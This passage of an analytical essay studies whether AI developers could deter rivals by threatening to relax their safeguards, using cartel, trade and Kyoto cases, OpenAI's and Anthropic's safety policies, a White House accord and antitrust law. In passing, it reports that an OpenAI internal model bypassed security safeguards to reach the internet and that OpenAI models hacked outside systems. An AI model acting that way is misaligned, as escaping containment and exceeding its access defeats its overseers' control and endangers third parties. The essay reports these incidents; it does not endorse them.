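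A country could also avoid the penalty by leaving the Kyoto Protocol. Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they rose well above that level. In December 2011 its government announced that it would withdraw, saying that staying in would mean buying about C$14 billion of emission credits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before anyone could apply the penalty. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but took no target for the second period, so they had no emissions allowance from which a penalty could be subtracted. The amendment that set the second-period targets came into force on 31 December 2020, the day that period ended.

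### What carries over to safeguards

The table compares the responses by whether the injured party stood to gain from them, the feature that matters most in Farrell and Maskin's test.

| Response to a breach or dispute | Would the injured party gain? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Forced purchases of citric acid | Yes | Carried out late, after bargaining over the amounts |
| Forced purchases of sorbates | Yes | Carried out in 1981, then abandoned at the offender's request |
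| Ending the citric acid cartel over price cuts | No | Threatened after two years of complaints, as the cartel was failing |
| Brazil's tariffs over cotton | Doubtful | Replaced by payments |
| Ecuador's retaliation over bananas | No | Never used |
| US and Chinese tariffs in 2025 | No | Carried out, then mostly removed within about a month |
| Kyoto's extra 30% | Very little | Never applied |

These cases broadly fit penance better than matching punishments. Injured parties pursued responses that benefited them, though they often accepted less than the rules allowed, and they mostly avoided or shortened responses that also hurt them. The sorbates producers and the German cement cartel are exceptions. The cement firms would all have gained from restoring their agreement but failed to do so. A handful of cases chosen because they are well documented cannot show how common either exception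 is.

The cartel evidence is also a biased sample. Asker and Nocke stress that it covers only cartels that prosecutors discovered and could prove a case against. Cartels whose threats nobody believed may have collapsed too soon to be detected, or never have formed. If a cartel's threats worked perfectly, no member would have cheated and there would be no punishment to record. The surviving records are therefore better evidence of how firms handle breaches than of how many breaches a threat prevents.

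The cases also differed in how much outside help the parties had. Cartels had to enforce their own agreements, but even they used chairmen, trade associations and consultants to count sales and calm disputes. Arbitrators found the United States in breach and decided how much retaliation by Brazil was fair. If A accuses B of lapsing, no comparable body can settle the facts or the size of A's response. A would have to judge its own complaint, and B could dispute both the accusation and the punishment.

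None of these punishments seriously endangers outsiders. A price war gives a cartel's customers cheaper goods, a forced purchase leaves them no worse off, and Kyoto's penalty would have reduced emissions. Tariffs do hurt importers and consumers outside the dispute, but they are unlikely to cause an irreversible disaster. Relaxed safeguards might cause one, so a government would press A to restore them as soon as possible. A threat to relax safeguards should therefore be harder to carry out than a threat of a price war, even when A would profit from relaxing them.

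The citric acid scheme suggests a safer response, in which B compensates A while both keep full safeguards. Competition law is the obstacle. Hammond lists compensation schemes among the common features of international cartels, so two leading AI companies that paid each other for breaches of a private agreement would probably attract an investigation unless a government had approved the arrangement.

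## What AI developers' policies threaten and what the companies have done

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish safety policies that depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI may loosen safeguards if a rival has made those safeguards less useful, and Anthropic promises stronger safeguards if its rivals have them too. Neither policy describes a punishment. Google DeepMind similarly said in 2025 that whether it adopts some protections might depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

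### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model counts as "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and as "Critical" if it opens a new one. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars.

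OpenAI's relaxation clause lets it lower its safeguard requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may lower them only in the same area of capability, so a rival's unprotected biology model would not justify weaker protection against cyberattacks. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced the clause, mentions only a rival that releases such a system, but the framework also covers a rival that builds one without releasing it, which would be much harder to confirm.

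A relaxation that adds almost no risk can still deter a rival, because in the earlier model with adjustable safeguards, B's loss from A's relaxation came mostly from competition. If A's relaxation added no danger at all, A would need to relax by about 0.17 to deter B, instead of about 0.15. A rival's main reason to fear a relaxation by OpenAI is that OpenAI would release models sooner and spend less on protecting them.

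The cap also allows for deterrence. B's most tempting lapse in that model is 0.4, so A could relax by 0.15 or 0.2 and still be more careful than B. But once B restores its safeguards, A cannot stay relaxed and still be more protective than B. If the cap applies for as long as the relaxation lasts, OpenAI would have to restore its own safeguards once its rival had done so, which would make penance impossible. If the cap applies only when OpenAI makes the change, the clause does not specify when the old requirements return. On either reading, OpenAI has not committed to staying relaxed after a rival offers to stop.

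Rivals' behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. Weak safeguards elsewhere could therefore change the outcome of an ordinary decision. OpenAI would not have to announce this, and an unannounced response would do little to deter rivals.

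The law may limit how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, sets out how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law. Under it, OpenAI decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable based on the scale and probability of harm and on its own safeguards. These criteria don't mention what rivals have done. The company says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework, including where its practices go beyond legal requirements. If so, the relaxation clause could remove only the protection that OpenAI provides beyond what the law requires.

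### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic used to have a clause much like OpenAI's. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, traces its history. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version of the policy went further and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. A company that can act on a forecast may deter its rivals less well, because a rival that meant to stop in time could face the response anyway.

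In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. According to Williams and Freund, the earlier version started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. The new version starts from weaker safeguards, and Anthropic adopts stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July contains three commitments that depend on competitors. First, if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will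 match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay until it can. Third, it will make a significant effort to match any competitor's much better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but it does not promise to delay anything to do so.

The commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Models may soon meet this definition. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought AI assistance explained much of the speedup. Anthropic's own test is stricter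 because it compares progress with the fastest rate over at least three earlier generations of models.

The table compares OpenAI's clause with the two commitments that can require Anthropic to delay.

| | OpenAI's clause | Anthropic, when it leads | Anthropic, when competitors are careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| What frees the company? | A rival's dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Losing its significant lead | One relevant competitor without a strong safety argument |
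| How far can protection fall? | Not to the rival's level, and not so far that overall risk rises meaningfully | To the level Anthropic promises whatever others do | To the level Anthropic promises whatever others do |
| When must it return? | No date or test | When Anthropic again has clear evidence of a lead | When Anthropic has strong evidence that all relevant competitors qualify |
| Who restores first? | Not specified | Not specified | The competitors |

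Anthropic promises to maintain a level of safeguards whatever other developers do. This level includes access controls, security measures, and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which the company calls its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic can also pause in situations that the commitments do not cover.

If every developer made Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, each would have to keep strong safeguards while all the others had them, but if none had them, none would have to go first. The promise could therefore help preserve a common standard, but it would not create one or rebuild one after several developers had lapsed. It also gives the least careful company a great deal of influence, because a single competitor without a strong safety argument releases Anthropic, even if four others have one.

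### Threat or best reply

Both companies defend these provisions by arguing that restraint by a single developer is futile. OpenAI points out that a rival's unprotected system limits how much its own safeguards can reduce risk. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic also hopes its commitments will help prevent a race to the bottom by reassuring other careful competitors. Neither company says it wants to deter rivals from dropping their safeguards.

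A provision can deter a rival even if nobody wrote it for that purpose. In the original two-developer game, A already prefers to relax its safeguards once B has relaxed, so B should believe that A will do so. The credibility problem arises only when B offers to restore its safeguards. The table shows B's average payoff, at δ = 0.8, if A restores full safeguards at the same time as B or one round later.

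| B's plan | A restores with B | A restores one round after B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep safeguards throughout | 3 | 3 |
| Lapse for one round, then restore | 3.4 | 2.92 |
| Lapse for good | 1.8 | 1.8 |

If A restores its safeguards at the same time as B, B loses from a permanent lapse but gains from a short one. The companies' policies seem closer to this case, since neither gives a reason to keep safeguards relaxed after everyone else has restored theirs.

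If A restores its safeguards one round late, the payoffs are the same as under one round of penance, even if A is just slow and intends no punishment. OpenAI wants rigorous confirmation before it relaxes its safeguards, and it could reasonably ask for equally good evidence before it restores them. Anthropic would need strong evidence about every relevant competitor, which might take months to collect. A rival that expected such a delay would have more to lose from a short lapse. But this works only if A is in no hurry, and a developer worried about its own models would try to shorten the wait.

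The futility argument makes quick forgiveness more likely. It assumes that A's safeguards prevent less harm once B has released a dangerous system, because a criminal whom A turns away can go to B. In the model with adjustable safeguards, by contrast, A's relaxation was more dangerous if B had relaxed too. If the companies are right, A gives up little safety by relaxing during B's lapse. But once B restores its safeguards, A's become useful again, and A has the strongest safety reason to restore them. A company that had relaxed because its safeguards were futile would find it hard to explain staying relaxed after that.

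There is an exception if B has done something it cannot undo, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. A's safeguards may then remain futile and A may keep them relaxed, so B should find the threat easy to believe. But the developers also lose what the threat was meant to protect, because they cannot withdraw the model by agreement.

### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for dropping its commitment to pause, none of which was a lapse by a particular competitor. First, tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but a long laboratory trial produced ambiguous results. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, some of the protections in the old policy, such as security against the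 most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. They were most worried about the loss of the pause commitment, because a company that had promised to pause would face far more criticism for releasing a dangerous model. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, which would mean relaxing safeguards without any lapse to punish.

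They nevertheless ended up more positive than they began. In their view, Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use its escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which they thought was the best of the three options. They were not more alarmed partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

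According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, also regards the move away from implied unilateral commitments as its biggest change. He defends it partly by arguing that regulation strong enough to keep risks low looks unlikely. Williams and Freund reply that if only regulation can solve a collective problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. The new policy partly addresses this. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must report what it has done to encourage regulation, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the decision.

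A company can easily rewrite its policy, and this is the most important lesson for a threat to relax safeguards. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, but competitors have no say. Suppose A's policy said that it would keep its safeguards relaxed for six months after a lapse by B. If B apologised and A wanted to forgive it, A's board could delete the six-month requirement.

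Rewriting a policy can damage a company's reputation. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's promises because they had believed the pause commitment was binding. A company that cared enough about its reputation might therefore keep to a punishment it would rather drop. But the public is much more likely to resent a company for abandoning a safeguard than for abandoning a plan to stay unsafe.

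Neither company is known to have invoked a relaxation clause, and OpenAI would have to announce it if it did. In its July policy, Anthropic describes the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, and adds that this "has not yet arisen". The clauses may have deterred rivals, or rivals may not yet have done anything that would trigger them. A company that finds its safeguards too burdensome can also change its policy, as Anthropic did, without invoking the clause.

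### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord asks each company to track dangerous capabilities and have systems to stop its models from launching cyberattacks, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Each company should also put a dedicated team in charge of these controls, hire an outside auditor to check them and set up an independent board committee to oversee the work. Companies had already adopted several of these practices.

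Trump called the accord "morally binding", and neither Basu nor Deutscher reports any penalty for ignoring it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord could both strengthen and weaken the threat in a relaxation clause. Outside auditors might give OpenAI and Anthropic the evidence that their policies require, so a rival could not hide a lapse for long. But the companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards, and they could use those meetings to settle a dispute. As in the laboratory experiments, people who expect to talk again have less reason to fear that a mutually harmful punishment will be carried out.

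On the same day, Basu reports, the *New York Times* published an article saying that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that was a lapse, it came close to testing how rivals react to one. The other developers signed a joint accord with OpenAI rather than announcing weaker safeguards. The theory predicts this when relaxing safeguards would hurt everyone, but the evidence is weak. The companies had presumably planned to sign before the article appeared, and they may have seen OpenAI's failure as a mistake that gave it no advantage worth punishing.

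### Restraint without a promise from rivals

Two developers have slowed down in recent months without waiting for the others. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its internal models bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January.

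Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks, and ABC News reports that the company will extend it if safety work has not gone well enough by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what people intend). Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety projects, and that the delay does not affect models already on sale. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

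Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. Yet Anthropic warns in its policy that a developer holding back alone may make the world less safe. These positions may be compatible because a short delay leaves Anthropic near the front, whereas the policy is concerned with a pause long enough to put careless developers in the lead.

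*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where readers disagreed about what it meant. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover, somebody inside would probably expose it. A third thought it was rational for Anthropic to want every leading developer to slow down but not to stop by itself unless it believes that disaster is otherwise inevitable.

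That reading fits what Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also wants legislation that would slow all the leading developers and prevent AI systems from improving themselves without limit.

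The delay's effect on Anthropic's threat to relax its safeguards depends on why the company chose to delay. If Anthropic gave up a real advantage because it thought its next model too dangerous to train yet, it resembles the safety-minded developer described earlier, and rivals should expect it to forgive a lapse quickly. If it gave up little, rivals learn less. There is no sign in its share price that it gave up much. ABC News reports that the shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the company had been listed for less than two weeks, and they may have risen for other reasons.

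Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic wants other companies to delay as well. Later that day Altman and Brockman published the OpenAI post that calls for shared safety standards. They also proposed limits that could change over time on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz's account of the post mentions no new delay at OpenAI. Rivals may need more than a few days to decide, so it is too early to conclude that none will follow. If OpenAI or Google did delay a model, that would be evidence that one developer's restraint can encourage another's. It would not show what happens after a breach, because no developer in this episode had broken an agreement and then asked the others to let it back in.

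### A penalty that does not require weaker safeguards

Amodei describes another way to put pressure on rivals, which he calls a race to the top. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the press.

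This has an advantage over a relaxation clause, which Amodei does not mention. If B lapses and loses engineers to A, the loss hurts B and helps A, as penance does, so A has no reason to call it off. A can also keep its safeguards throughout. A could not easily cancel the penalty anyway, because the engineers make their own decisions. In the original game, B gains 2 by lapsing for a round. If lapsing also made B lose staff and customers worth more than 2, B would have no reason to lapse, even if A forgave it at once.

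The evidence for this effect is mostly Amodei's own account, and he has an interest in believing it. He also thinks the effect works best for the company in the lead, which gives a careful developer a reason to stay ahead and keep the race going. Engineers and customers can respond only to lapses they know about, and a rival that offers higher pay or a better model may keep them anyway. Still, a developer that wanted to discourage lapses could publicise its rivals' failures and recruit their staff before it considered weakening its own safeguards.

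### Whether rivals may lawfully restore restraint

The theory so far assumes that A and B can meet after a lapse and agree to start again, but competition law might prevent this. The Sherman Act forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by two leading developers to hold back their models could look like an agreement to limit supply.

An agreement that restricts competition can be illegal even if its purpose is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price when bidding for work. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures, but the Court held that a group cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition is itself harmful. An agreement between A and B to slow down because racing is dangerous would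 be open to the same objection. A shared technical standard would be legally safer, because courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against any harm to competition.

White House support would not necessarily protect AI developers from antitrust liability. In 1940 the Supreme Court considered a scheme in which oil companies bought surplus petrol to support its price. The companies said that federal officials had known about the scheme and approved, but the Court replied that such informal approval gives no immunity. AI developers that wanted more certainty could ask the Department of Justice how it would view a particular plan, or ask Congress for an exemption. They may also lobby together for a law that slows them all, which is much safer than agreeing privately to slow down.

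Even a public offer can lead to legal action. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. On a call with investors, the company had said that it would end a price war if its only competitor stopped pursuing its customers, and would return to low prices otherwise. Valassis settled, so no court decided whether the statement was illegal. Much like a relaxation clause, the statement combined an offer of restraint with a warning. A regulator would probably be more lenient toward an offer to keep safeguards than an offer to keep prices high, but a developer's lawyers might still prefer vague wording.

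Agreements that limit protection can also break European law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. If A and B agreed in advance to respond to any lapse by relaxing their safeguards together, their agreement would be similar, and harder to defend than one to keep strong safeguards.

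Legal risk could make punishments more credible if, as in McCutcheon's model, it kept companies from meeting again after a lapse. But the White House accord already provides for regular meetings. More importantly, developers may be able to return to restraint without meeting. If another developer publicly restores its safeguards and Anthropic finds the evidence strong enough, Anthropic's policy could require it to match those safeguards. The Sherman Act's ban on restrictive agreements does not cover companies that respond independently to each other's actions.

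Penance is harder to arrange in this way. B has to know how long it must keep its safeguards while A does not, and A has to know that B will accept this. If they settled the terms by talking, they would be agreeing that one of them should compete at a disadvantage for a fixed time, and a court might see that as a cartel enforcing its rules. So the law probably obstructs penance more than forgiveness.
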